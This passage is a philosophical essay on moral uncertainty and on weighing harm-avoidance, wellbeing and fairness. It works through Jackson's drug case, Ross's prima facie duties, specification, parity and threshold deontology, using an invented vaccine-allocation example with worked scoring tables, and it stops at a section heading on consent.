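# How to act when harm-avoidance, wellbeing and fairness conflict: moral uncertainty and the weighing of many people's claims

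## The principles, the kinds of doubt, and a case with numbers

A moral principle is a general reason for or against acts of a certain kind. For example, relieving someone's pain counts in an act's favour, and injuring someone counts against it. Most people accept several such principles, which usually favour the same act in everyday life but conflict in harder cases. A vaccination campaign may save many people and kill a few, and the fairest way of sharing out a scarce medicine may save fewer lives than an unfair one. Anyone deciding such a case needs some view of how much each principle matters, and will often have to act without being sure of that view. Philosophers use the term *moral uncertainty* for doubt about which moral principles or theories are correct, as opposed to doubt about the facts. In this literature, a *moral theory* ranks or scores a person's options by the strength of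 the moral case for each. Utilitarianism, which ranks options by the total wellbeing they produce, is a familiar example. A single principle, if treated as decisive, counts as a very simple moral theory.

Medical ethics has a standard list of four principles, which comes from a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. The University of Washington's *Principles of Bioethics* lists them as respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice.

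To *promote wellbeing* is to make people's lives go better, counting everyone the act affects and preferring larger gains to smaller ones. The act that does the most good in total can still be terrible for someone, as when a drug cures thousands of patients and poisons a handful. To *do no harm* is to avoid injuring or killing people oneself. This principle covers what a person causes, not what she fails to prevent, so a doctor who withholds a risky treatment can fully obey it even if patients die whom the treatment would have saved.

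To *be fair* is to treat people with equal claims equally, and to give them equal chances when there is not enough for everyone. A person has a claim on someone's help when her wellbeing is at stake, and the claim is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. If sending all of a hospital's medicine to the nearest patients would save the most lives, equally sick people across town would still have good reason to complain. To *respect autonomy* is to let competent people decide matters that are chiefly their own, which includes telling them what they need to know and accepting a refusal. When a patient refuses a life-saving transfusion, respecting her autonomy conflicts with protecting her wellbeing, even though no one else's interests are involved.

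A list like this does not specify how much weight each principle should get. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that duties of this kind bind unless a stronger duty conflicts with them, and that a person finds her actual duty by weighing all of them in each case. His view explains how the principles can conflict without any of them being false, but it provides no method for weighing them.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about morality

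People can be unsure what to do because they do not know what will happen or because they do not know what matters. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who could spend £20 on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. If she wonders whether the nets will reach the children, her doubt is factual, and better information could remove it. But she could know everything relevant about the nets and still be unsure whether she is obliged to give the money, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are. More information about the nets would not resolve that doubt. A government considering a carbon tax can face the same problem. Its members may agree on what the tax would cost people alive now and how it would benefit people in the future, but not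 know how to weigh the two groups' interests.

MacAskill and colleagues think that moral doubt is normal and that many people have less of it than they should. Ethical arguments depend on subtle distinctions, equally well-read and reflective people reach opposite conclusions, and people are overconfident in almost every field where anyone can check. In psychological research cited in their book, people who say they are 98 per cent certain of something are wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Nobody can check fundamental moral beliefs this way, so we can only infer that people are overconfident about ethics too, but it is hard to see why ethics would be an exception.

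Philosophers describe both kinds of doubt using *credences*, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. A credence of 1 means being certain that a claim is true, and a credence of 0.5 means thinking it as likely to be true as false. Few people could honestly report a credence as exact as 0.45, but MacAskill and colleagues use such figures for convenience and believe that their arguments would also hold with vaguer ones.

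### What one ought to do, and what one ought to do in doubt

Frank Jackson published the standard example in 1991. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint and can choose from three drugs. Drug A would very probably ease the complaint, though some of it would remain. Drugs B and C are riskier, because one is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, and Jill has no means of telling them apart.

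The *objective* "ought" is what a person ought to do given the truth, whether or not she can find it out. In this sense, Jill ought to prescribe the cure, whichever drug that is. The *subjective* "ought" is what a person ought to do given her doubts. In this sense, she plainly ought to prescribe drug A, because any other choice would risk John's life for slightly better skin. Some philosophers also distinguish a *prospective* "ought", which depends on a person's evidence rather than her beliefs. Jill has read the literature carefully and believes what it supports, so the prospective and subjective "oughts" agree in her case.

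Jackson's story contains no figures, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns +90 to a partial cure, +100 to a full cure and −100 to John's death. It treats B and C as equally likely to be the drug that would kill him.

| Drug | If B is the cure (0.5) | If C is the cure (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +90 | +90 | 90 |
| B | +100 | −100 | 0 |
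| C | −100 | +100 | 0 |

The last column gives each drug's *expected value*. To find it, multiply the value of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results:

expected value = (probability₁ × value₁) + (probability₂ × value₂) + …

Drug B has an expected value of (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −100) = 0. Drug A has an expected value of 90, because its outcome is worth 90 in either case.

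The table shows that a person in doubt should not always do whatever is most likely to be objectively right. Drugs B and C each have an even chance of being the objectively right prescription, while Jill knows that one of them would be better than drug A. She should still prescribe A, because the possible mistake with B or C is so large. Choosing the option most likely to be right ignores how bad a mistake would be.

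The verdict doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. With these values, Jill would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that B was the cure before its expected value exceeded A's. In the calculation, A is certain to work, whereas Jackson's Jill thinks this only very likely, but the difference matters little. If A had a one-in-ten chance of doing nothing, and doing nothing had a value of 0, A's expected value would still be 81.

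The values in such a table can stand for *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the reasons for an option according to a given moral theory, rather than for how good the outcomes are. A theory that forbids killing can score prescribing the fatal drug lower than the badness of John's death alone would explain, because Jill would be the one who killed him. So people who think morality is about more than results can use the method, although some of them reject it on other grounds. Plain averaging assumes a neutral attitude to risk, but a cautious person might reasonably give the worst outcomes extra weight. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, suggests that where the risks fall mainly on one person or group, it may sometimes be better to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

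Not everyone accepts the verdict on Jill. Fred Feldman discussed a case with the same structure in 1986 and held that the doctor ought to give the drug that would in fact work best. Mason takes this to show that the example is not an argument by itself, since a determined objectivist can reject the intuition. Jackson also argues that a theory of ethics has to guide action, and that "prescribe whichever drug is the cure" gives Jill no guidance. Mason is not convinced by that either, and cites a case of Holly Smith's in which the evidence-based standard also fails to give guidance. A doctor called Harry must choose among three treatments. At worst, the patient could lose the use of a foot with the first, the left hand with the second, or the right hand with the third, in rising order of badness. Harry knows this but none of the probabilities. A colleague who does know them tells him that the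 treatment that endangers the foot is not the best choice on the evidence. Harry now knows that the treatment with the mildest risk fails the standard, but not which of the other two meets it. Mason still concludes that rightness depends on what a reasonable person would believe and value in the agent's position, arguing that morality requires people to account for uncertainty when they rank their options, where they can.

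*Living with Uncertainty*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sets out Michael Zimmerman's objections to both extremes. He argues that people are too ignorant to identify the objectively best act, so it is odd to say that they are obliged to perform it. He also argues that if duty depended only on a person's beliefs, it would depend on her prejudices too. Many philosophers accept several senses of "ought". Jill may say afterwards that B would have been the right drug, her patient may say that she was right not to risk it, and neither has to be mistaken. But a person who is still deciding does not know which act is best, so only the "ought" that takes account of her doubts can help her.

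### The same problem when the doubt is moral

MacAskill and colleagues give a moral version of Jackson's case. Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, who is a chimpanzee. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives with a disability, and the book sets her welfare at 50. If Charlotte gets it all, she recovers completely, at 100. If Susan splits the vial, both survive, each at 49. Susan is sure of these facts and sure that welfare adds up. She is unsure whether a chimpanzee's welfare has no moral value or the same value as a human's, and she gives each view a credence of 0.5.

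| Option | If chimpanzee welfare has no value | If it has full value |
|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on both views, by 1 point on one and 2 on the other. Either of the other choices is right on one view but falls 50 points short on the other. Jill's choice has the same structure. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that it would be morally reckless for Susan not to split the vial, although some philosophers deny that moral doubt affects what anyone ought to do.

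Catholic theologians debated how to act on doubtful moral opinions long before anyone expressed doubt in numbers. In the 1570s Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican professor at Salamanca, taught that a person may follow a probable opinion even when the opposite opinion is more probable. As Schuessler (2026) explains in *Probabilitas*, "probable" then meant supported by good reasons or competent authorities, so an opinion and its denial could both be probable. Medina's doctrine, called probabilism, relaxed an older norm of following the more probable opinion or the safer one. Most Catholic theologians soon accepted it, and the Jesuits did much to develop it. The Jansenists, a strict movement within the Church, replied that a doubtful person must take the safer course. One of them, Sinnichius, held that even a most probable opinion in favour of liberty was not enough to act on. Blaise Pascal satirised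 the Jesuits in the fifth of his *Provincial Letters* (1656), in which a cheerful monk explains that "the opinion of a single grave doctor is all that is requisite". According to Catholic Answers' *Probabilism* (2019), Rome condemned both extremes. In 1679 Innocent XI rejected the lax view that a slightly probable opinion is enough, and in 1690 Alexander VIII rejected Sinnichius's rule. Probabilism still kept a reputation for moral decadence, which Tutino (2018) disputes in *Uncertainty in post-Reformation Catholicism*.

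Philosophers took up the question again towards the end of the twentieth century, often in connection with abortion, and the debate grew quickly after Lockhart published *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). According to Weatherson's (2002) review, the book's main principle is that people should perform the acts they are most confident are permissible. A diner who has some doubt about whether eating sirloin is permissible, and none about tofu, should therefore order the tofu, which is close to the Jansenists' caution. Lockhart then amends the principle so that, if rightness comes in degrees, people should maximise the expected rightness of what they do. This takes into account the size of a possible wrong as well as its probability.

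### The vaccine case

Jill and Susan each have one or two people to consider and can compare their options on a single scale. Public decisions are rarely that simple. The following case and all its numbers are invented.

A dangerous infection has reached a town. The health officer has a vaccine that in rare cases kills the person who receives it, and must choose one of three plans.

*Compel* makes vaccination compulsory throughout the port district. It prevents 94 deaths from the infection, and the vaccine causes 4. The plan also overrides residents' refusals.

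*Offer* opens clinics that serve whoever comes. It prevents 76 deaths and causes 1.

Under *Lottery*, the officer gives out a smaller supply of safer doses by drawing lots among volunteers from the whole town. This prevents 40 deaths and causes none.

The districts' chances of getting the vaccine differ by 50 percentage points under Compel and by 20 under Offer, and are equal under Lottery.

| Option | Wellbeing: net deaths prevented | Harm: deaths caused | Fairness: gap between districts' chances (percentage points) |
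|---|---|---|---|
| Compel | 90 | 4 | 50 |
| Offer | 75 | 1 | 20 |
| Lottery | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| *Officer's credence in the principle* | *0.45* | *0.30* | *0.25* |

Higher numbers are better in the wellbeing column and worse in the other two. The wellbeing figure is deaths prevented minus deaths caused, so for Compel it is 94 − 4 = 90. The table deliberately counts each death from the vaccine twice, in the wellbeing column as a life lost like any other and in the harm column as a death caused by the officer's plan. The harm column is there for people who think killing is worse than letting die, though someone who cares only about wellbeing will think it redundant. The fairness column is a crude measure because it records only how far the chances differ, not whether one district needed the vaccine more.

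Suppose the officer knows all these figures for certain, so her remaining doubt is moral. A credence of 0.45 in wellbeing means she thinks it 45 per cent likely that promoting wellbeing ought to settle the choice, and the credences in harm-avoidance and fairness work the same way. Autonomy has no column or credence, and enters the case through the fact that Compel forces an injection on people who have said no.

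Judged by wellbeing alone, Compel is best, Offer second and Lottery last. Harm-avoidance and fairness each reverse that order. The officer gives wellbeing more credence than either of the other two principles, but gives those two a combined 0.55. Moving from Compel to Offer leads to a net 15 more deaths, with 3 fewer people killed by the vaccine, and narrows the gap by 30 points. Moving from Offer to Lottery leads to a net 35 more deaths, with 1 fewer person killed by the vaccine, and closes the remaining 20 points.

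Offer is like Jackson's drug A, because the officer can be certain that it is not the best option on any of the three principles. It is harder to say whether Offer is also the sensible choice, as drug A was for Jill. She could compare John's death with his skin complaint on one scale, but the officer's three columns are in different units, and nothing in the table determines how many points of unfairness are as serious as one death.

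## Telling a real conflict from an apparent one, and weighing principles within one moral view

The health officer needs to decide how heavily to weigh deaths against unfairness only if her principles really conflict. Many apparent conflicts disappear once someone learns more about the situation or works out what the principles require in it. So she should first ask what kind of conflict she has, and whether she is in moral doubt at all.

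### Would better facts remove the conflict?

The University of Washington guide treats getting accurate facts as an essential part of weighing principles. Several American states once required couples to take an HIV test before marrying, which seemed to set the safety of spouses and children against people's freedom to refuse. Beauchamp and Childress opposed the policy in their textbook, largely on the facts. According to Tomlinson's *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress*, they pointed out that compulsory tests found few infections that voluntary testing would have missed, and that nobody had shown the tests prevented any. They held that counselling and voluntary tests protected families better. If they were right, the states did not have to choose between welfare and autonomy.

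Sometimes the missing fact is an option that nobody has offered. A car accident left Larry McAfee quadriplegic and dependent on a ventilator. He wanted to disconnect it and die, and a Georgia court upheld his right to do so. The textbook treats this as a case in which a patient's autonomy outweighed the state's interest in preserving life. But McAfee later withdrew his demand, after disability groups offered him alternatives to the hospitals and institutions where he had been living.

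Discoveries like this are impossible in the vaccine case, because by stipulation the officer knows all the figures and has only three plans. A real officer would first ask whether something like mobile clinics could narrow the gap between districts under Offer without increasing deaths.

### Would stating the principles more exactly remove it?

In 1990 the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed *specification*, a method of adding detail to a broad principle, such as who owes what to whom and in which circumstances, until it no longer conflicts with another. Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, applies it to physicians who also do research. They owe their present patients the best care and future patients new knowledge. One specification forbids physicians from using their own patients as research subjects. If that rule would sometimes leave everyone worse off,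 another specification allows both roles as long as physicians tell their patients about them and about any conflict of interest.

Specification can also help when autonomy conflicts with welfare. Tomlinson discusses a patient whose myelogram, an X-ray of the spinal canal, shows inconclusive signs of a serious condition. The patient asks for the result before a further test can confirm it, and the physician expects the news to cause distress. "Tell patients about their condition" and "spare patients distress" now seem to conflict. Suppose the physician specifies the first as a duty to answer questions truthfully, including by saying when a result is inconclusive, but not to volunteer every possible diagnosis. She specifies the second as a duty to choose the timing and manner of bad news with care, but never to lie. She can then satisfy both by saying that the scan was inconclusive and offering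 to discuss everything after the next test. If the patient accepts, Tomlinson sees no conflict with autonomy. If the patient presses her about what the scan might mean, she must answer honestly under the first duty.

But a specification can conceal a decision about which principle matters more. The one here kept the rule against lying intact and narrowed the duty to prevent distress. Thomas Percival, a British physician who wrote an influential code of medical ethics in 1803, would have specified the principles differently, because he held that patients lose their right to the truth when it might kill them. Beauchamp answers that a good specification makes a person's principles and her firmest judgements about cases support one another better, though he grants that justifying one is complicated. Tomlinson suspects that specification depends on balancing anyway. A specification has probably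 gone wrong if the new rule fits only the case that prompted it and its author would drop it in the next one.

### Is the doubt about weights, or about whether a principle counts at all?

A conflict that remains after both questions may still involve no moral uncertainty. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. He is sure that promises bind and that he ought to relieve distress, and he is sure which duty is stronger here. His duties conflict, but he has no moral uncertainty, because he gives a credence of 1 to a single moral view that contains both duties and their weights.

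Ross thinks that someone who justifiably breaks a promise to a friend should still feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and should make it up to the friend somehow. So feeling torn is poor evidence that a person is in moral doubt.

Other people are sure that two principles count but unsure how much. Suppose the health officer accepts all three of her principles and thinks that each 10 points of unfairness are as bad as 2 deaths. She also adds a penalty for each person the vaccine kills, on top of the life lost:

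score = net deaths prevented − (penalty × deaths caused) − (0.2 × gap in points)

| Penalty for each death caused | Compel | Offer | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 69 | 40 |
| 3 | 68 | 68 | 40 |
| 4 | 64 | 67 | 40 |

An officer who is certain that the penalty should be 4 ought to choose Offer. She has no moral uncertainty, even though Offer is not the best plan on any single principle. If she thinks the penalty could be anything from 2 to 4, she is morally uncertain without doubting any of the principles. She can still rule out Lottery, which loses by a wide margin at every penalty in that range.

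Susan, who had to divide a drug between a woman and a chimpanzee, was unsure whether the chimpanzee's welfare counted at all. This kind of doubt widens the range of possible weights to include zero, so it is less likely that every weight she takes seriously will favour the same option. The officer's original credences reflect a still larger doubt, about which one of the principles should decide the matter alone.

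### Weighing duties by judgement

Ross called the duty to keep a promise a "prima facie duty", though he apologised for the phrase because it suggests an appearance that may be false. Philosophers now often call this a *pro tanto* duty, meaning a duty that always counts, even when another outweighs it. His provisional list contains duties to keep promises, repair wrongs, return favours, distribute happiness according to merit, help others, improve oneself and avoid injuring people. An act usually falls under several of these at once, and they combine much as the forces on a body together determine its movement.

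Ross argues that we have other duties besides producing the most good. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. If our only duty were to produce the most good, we ought to break the promise, but Ross thinks only a much larger difference would justify this. A utilitarian can reply that broken promises damage trust, so breaking the promise would actually produce less good. Ross answers that we can raise the benefit of breaking it until it slightly outweighs that damage too, and the promise will still seem binding. He also imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it could not affect anyone's trust in promises, yet Ross thinks the duty remains.

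Ross gives only rough guidance about weights. The duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help, so we should not normally kill one person to keep another alive. Promises, debts of gratitude and the repair of wrongs also weigh heavily. Beyond that he sees no general rules and quotes Aristotle's remark that "the decision rests with perception". He compares reaching a final verdict to judging a poem, whose overall merit nobody deduces from its separate beauties and defects. He thinks we can be certain of his general principles but hardly ever of how they apply, so anyone who acts on a verdict takes a "moral risk".

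Beauchamp and Childress likewise refuse to rank their four principles, but the 1994 edition of their textbook, as Tomlinson quotes it, sets conditions for overriding one. There must be better reasons for acting on the overriding principle than on the overridden one. The action must have a realistic chance of achieving its aim, and there must be no morally preferable alternative. The agent must also infringe the overridden principle no more than the aim requires and try to limit the bad effects.

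Under these conditions, the health officer would have to show, before choosing Compel, that home visits or paid time off could not achieve the same coverage and that exempting some residents would lose most of the benefit. But Tomlinson argues that the last four conditions only remove avoidable conflicts, while applying the first requires having already made the judgement it should guide. So even if she showed all this, she could not use the conditions to decide whether saving a net 15 lives justifies overriding people's refusals.

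### Ranking the principles

A strict ranking of principles would make such judgements unnecessary. The officer would compare her plans on the top principle and consult the next one only to break a tie. Ross attributes a view of this kind to Kant, on which duties such as keeping promises and paying debts may never be broken to relieve distress. On that view, Ross would have to keep his trivial appointment rather than help the victims of the accident.

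If fairness ranks first, the officer must choose Lottery over Offer because Lottery closes the 20-point gap between the districts, even though it prevents a net 40 deaths and Offer would prevent 75. She would have to make the same choice even if the gap were 1 point and Offer would save a million people. Lower-ranked principles hardly ever matter, because they only decide between options that tie exactly on the top one, and such ties are rare. A ranking is more plausible if the top principle forbids something as grave as killing, though even then many people think a large enough benefit could justify an exception. There is good reason to reject a ranking that lets a trivial gain on one principle outweigh a vast loss on another.

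### Is balancing only intuition?

The philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert objected that the four-principles method, which they called "principlism", has no systematic way to resolve conflicts between its principles. Tomlinson supports this objection with one of Beauchamp and Childress's own examples, in which a physician has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient will die unless she stays at the hospital. Beauchamp and Childress say that the patient's life gives her a good and sufficient reason to stay. Tomlinson agrees that it is a reason, but notes that they give no argument that it outweighs the promise. The omission is harmless in this example because nobody disagrees, but it matters in McAfee's case, where people do. Elsewhere in the book, Beauchamp and Childress say that overriding a patient's choice becomes easier to justify as the harm becomes graver and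 less reversible. That seems to favour keeping McAfee on the ventilator, and they do not explain why it doesn't.

Ross had already answered a similar charge by replying that his opponents rely on judgement too. Anyone who thinks knowledge and pleasure are both good must sometimes decide which is the greater good, without a formula. This reply works against his main rivals but not against someone who values only pleasure, though Ross doubts that such a person could trace all of an act's effects on people's pleasure. Beauchamp adds that law depends on judgement in the same way, and that principles still limit the considerations a judgement may rest on. Gillon (1994), in *Medical ethics*, advises people to choose between conflicting principles using whatever moral theory they prefer, which does not help someone who is unsure which theory is right. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues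 that nobody can specify or balance principles without a theory of what is good and bad for human beings, and that principlism lacks one.

Tomlinson is right that the conditions for overriding a principle do not determine how much weight each principle should get. But weighing by judgement need not be arbitrary, because a person can say which features of a case would change her verdict and then check whether she treats them the same way in the next case.

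### How people weigh principles

Psychologists have tested whether people do this. Page (2012), in *The four principles*, asked 94 first-year psychology students in Australia to compare six principles in pairs: the four from medical ethics, plus confidentiality and truth-telling. A standard technique turned each student's 15 comparisons into weights that sum to 1. On average, avoiding harm received 0.25; justice, autonomy and confidentiality 0.16 each; helping others 0.15; and truth-telling 0.12.

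The students also judged four medical scenarios, including a blood transfusion for the child of Jehovah's Witnesses and a patient's request to die. None of the weights correlated significantly with their judgements, and the largest correlation was 0.17 in size. The study could have missed a weak connection, because it had so few students and their weights varied little. The students' comparisons were also inconsistent, averaging about 0.32 on a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is random answering. The technique's inventor recommends no more than 0.10.

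A much larger experiment found more consistent judgments. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, gave 1,745 people a dilemma about a war that one country is certain to win. In one version, fighting on with conventional weapons would kill 6 million soldiers, while a bombing that killed 4 million civilians would end the war at once and save nearly all of those soldiers. Participants could also choose a compromise, sacrificing some civilians to save some soldiers, with every 4 civilians killed saving about 6 soldiers. They answered 21 versions with different numbers, then the same 21 again after a change in who had supported the war or volunteered to fight. Of the participants, 71 per cent chose a compromise in at least one of the two rounds.

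The researchers then looked for contradictions. Someone who picks one combination of survivors over a second contradicts herself if she later picks the second when she could have had the first plus more survivors. When both groups were in the war against their will, 71 per cent of participants never contradicted themselves, even indirectly through a chain of choices. Simulated participants who answered at random produced a median of 61 contradictions. People who always spare every civilian are bound to be consistent, but 59 per cent of those who made compromises had no contradictions either.

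Their weights also changed sensibly with each group's willingness. On a scale where 0.5 means valuing civilians and soldiers equally, the average weight on civilians was 0.61 when neither group was willing. It rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war.

The psychologist Joshua Greene, who explains moral dilemmas as a contest between emotional reactions and deliberate reasoning, replied that his theory does not deny that people can compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that the theory cannot explain why people's compromises are so consistent. Whichever side is right about the mechanism, the results count against the idea that intuitive weighing must be haphazard. They do not show that the weights are correct, since a person can consistently undervalue soldiers' lives. *The Influence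 of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making*, an eye-tracking study, also cautions that real decisions seldom come with such explicit death tolls.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Page asked how important each principle was in general, while Guzmán and colleagues varied the numbers within one kind of case. If Ross is right that the strength of a duty depends on the circumstances, there may be no general weight for a questionnaire to measure. Someone who wants to know how she weighs principles would do better to change the details of a case and see when her verdict changes than to rank the principles in the abstract.

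### When neither option is better and they are not equal

She may be unable to reach a verdict. Two values are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures both, as may be true of financial security and intellectual excitement. People can often still compare incommensurable things. Chang observes in *Hard Choices* that a lifetime's achievement clearly contributes more to a person's wellbeing than a slice of apple pie, though nobody can say how many slices it is worth.

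Some comparisons are harder. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, considers a career in law and one in philosophy, chosen so that neither seems better than the other. They don't seem equally good either. If they were, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary would make the legal career better than the philosophical one, and it does not seem to. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*.

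The officer can use it to test whether two plans are tied. With a penalty of exactly 3, Compel and Offer both scored 68, so one more life saved under Compel would have made it the better plan. If she finds the plans hard to compare and one more life does not make the choice easier, they were not tied, and the weights of her principles are less exact than those in the table.

One objection is that she may not know which plan is better. Chang replies that ignorance cannot explain every such case. A person who has tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may know everything relevant to comparing them and still find that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. This is convincing for drinks, where a person's own taste settles the question, but less so for a vaccination plan, where one could more easily be mistaken.

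Philosophers also disagree about what follows if she is not mistaken. Joseph Raz concludes that such options are *incomparable*. Chang thinks that many of them are comparable but *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She imagines a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to the hopeless Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. A slight change in one respect should not make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo, even if neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. Chang's argument resembles the old one that losing one hair never makes a man bald, and John Broome suspects that "better than" is merely vague in such cases. Chang denies that her argument depends on vagueness.

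The same structure can arise between moral requirements. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, who had already lost a son to the war. Some philosophers regard such cases as *moral dilemmas* in the strict sense, meaning that the person acts wrongly whatever he does. Ross's distinction allows a milder reading, in which both duties are real and the young man will have something to regret either way, but he may follow either duty if neither outweighs the other.

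If two options are exactly equal, a person can flip a coin. If they are incomparable, Raz thinks she may reasonably take the one she wants. *Hard Choices* objects that her desire either was already counted in the comparison or changes the question. If the options are on a par, Chang holds that she may *drift* into one without committing to it, or *commit* to some feature of it, such as the security of a legal career, and so give herself a new reason to choose it.

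Either response can go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose someone gives up the legal job with the extra $1,000 for philosophy, and later gives up philosophy for the legal job without the extra money. Each move is permissible by itself, but she ends up with a worse job than she started with. Commitment may not prevent this, because Chang thinks a person can undo a commitment at any time. So someone facing such a series should take her earlier choices into account.

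Commitment is also a better way to choose a career than to make a public decision. If Compel and Offer are on a par, residents who object to compulsory vaccination can fairly say that the officer's personal commitment to saving more lives gives them no reason to accept compulsion. She could instead put the choice to the town council or a public vote. Beauchamp counts such procedures and authorities among the legitimate ways to resolve a conflict of principles.

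## Setting the limits on causing harm

The harm column in the officer's table matters only if causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If it is, she has to decide how much worse, whether a victim's consent makes a difference, and what to do about plans that might kill someone but probably won't.

### Causing harm and allowing it

A runaway train is about to kill five people. A bystander can throw a switch and send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people think she may do this. *Murderer At The Switch* (Mahon, 2021) reports Paul Guyer's claim that even Kant's moral philosophy supports it. In a second case, she can stop the train only by pushing a stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people think she must not, although this too would kill one person and save five.

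Someone who counts only deaths has to treat the two cases alike. The usual explanation of the difference is that the pusher uses the stranger's body to stop the train, so her plan fails if he gets away. The bystander's plan at the switch would still work if the person on the side track escaped. On this view, deaths caused as a side effect, such as those from vaccines, are easier to justify than deaths the plan requires.

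The rule against pushing is a *constraint*, a rule against doing something even when doing it would prevent more of the same. Philosophers who accept constraints are *deontologists*. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar, a deontologist, shares Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help, which is why a surgeon may not kill one patient for organs that would save five others. The main argument for this view is that the alternative permits too much. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) points out that if causing harm were no worse than allowing it, nobody could object to bombing civilians whenever that reduced the total deaths in a war.

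Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the switch case famous, later decided that the bystander may not throw the switch either. She imagined a third track on which the bystander herself is standing. Few of us would turn the train onto ourselves, and Thomson argued that we are therefore not entitled to turn it onto a stranger, any more than we may steal a wallet to give to charity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a few people would make the sacrifice, and that usually there is no third track. Thomson thought turning the train was wrong even without one.

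James Rachels attacked the distinction between killing and letting die with two cases that differ in almost nothing else. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to gain an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. But other pairs of cases seem to show the opposite, so one pair cannot settle the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm explains this by arguing that the same feature can matter in one context and not in another. Warren Quinn answered that the distinction concerns what can justify an act, not how wicked the agent is. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so comparing them does not test the distinction.

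*Shouldn't it matter to the victim* develops a simpler objection, that the distinction should not matter to the people in danger. In the vaccine case, a resident who dies of the infection loses as much as one who dies of the injection. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, defends a related argument by Kacper Kowalczyk about a footbridge case with one person on the bridge and two on the track. Suppose nobody knows which of the three is on the bridge. Each has a one-in-three chance of surviving if the bystander does nothing and a two-in-three chance if she pushes, so each has reason to want her to push.

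A deontologist can reply that a person has a say over what others do to her body, and that wanting a policy to go ahead is not the same as agreeing to it. This is a good reason to give some extra weight to the deaths one causes, but a weaker reason to give them enormous weight, because the people the officer fails to save have just as much to lose.

### Absolute constraints and constraints that give way

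Like Kant, some other philosophers hold that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives the example of Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that nobody may knowingly punish the innocent. An officer who holds that killing is wrong whatever the consequences, and counts every death from the vaccine as a killing, must choose Lottery, however many more people Offer would save.

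Most people who find that unacceptable still don't want to go back to counting bodies. They can hold that the constraint gives way at a threshold, when enough is at stake. For the officer, the threshold is a weight on each death she causes:

score = deaths prevented − (weight × deaths caused)

| Weight of one death caused | Compel | Offer | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 75 | 40 |
| 3 | 82 | 73 | 40 |
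| 6 | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| 20 | 14 | 56 | 40 |
| 36 | −50 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | −106 | 26 | 40 |

At a weight of 1, causing a death is no worse than failing to prevent one, and the scores are the net figures from the original table.

The threshold should apply to the extra deaths an option prevents and causes compared with the alternative, but it is easy to apply it to the option's totals instead. Compared with Offer, which the officer could choose instead, Compel prevents only 18 more deaths and causes 3 more, a ratio of 6 to 1. Someone who thinks that killing one person requires saving at least ten should therefore reject Compel, even though it prevents 94 deaths and causes 4 in total, a ratio of more than 23 to 1. She should accept Offer, because it prevents 36 more deaths than Lottery and causes 1 more.

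Larry Alexander objects that thresholds are arbitrary. Why should a constraint give way at 20 lives and not at 19? In the words of *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), he worries that thresholds are "alien additions made by a theory desperate to avoid otherwise devastating counterexamples".

The objection is strong against a threshold that works like a switch. Suppose killing is forbidden outright when fewer than 20 lives are at stake, and is no worse than letting die when more than 20 are. One more life would then remove the victim's whole complaint. With a weight of 20 instead, the case for killing one person to save 21 is only slightly stronger than the case against, and the victim's complaint counts as much as it did before. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* defends a similar answer in the debate about which beings have moral status, arguing that crossing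 a threshold there brings a moderate rather than radical change.

This does not explain why the weight should be 20. But the same is true of every weight that Ross leaves to judgement, and the officer may not need an exact figure. Offer scores best at every weight between 6 and 36, so if she is confident that killing is between 6 and 36 times as bad as letting die, she doesn't need to settle on a more precise weight.

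### Consent

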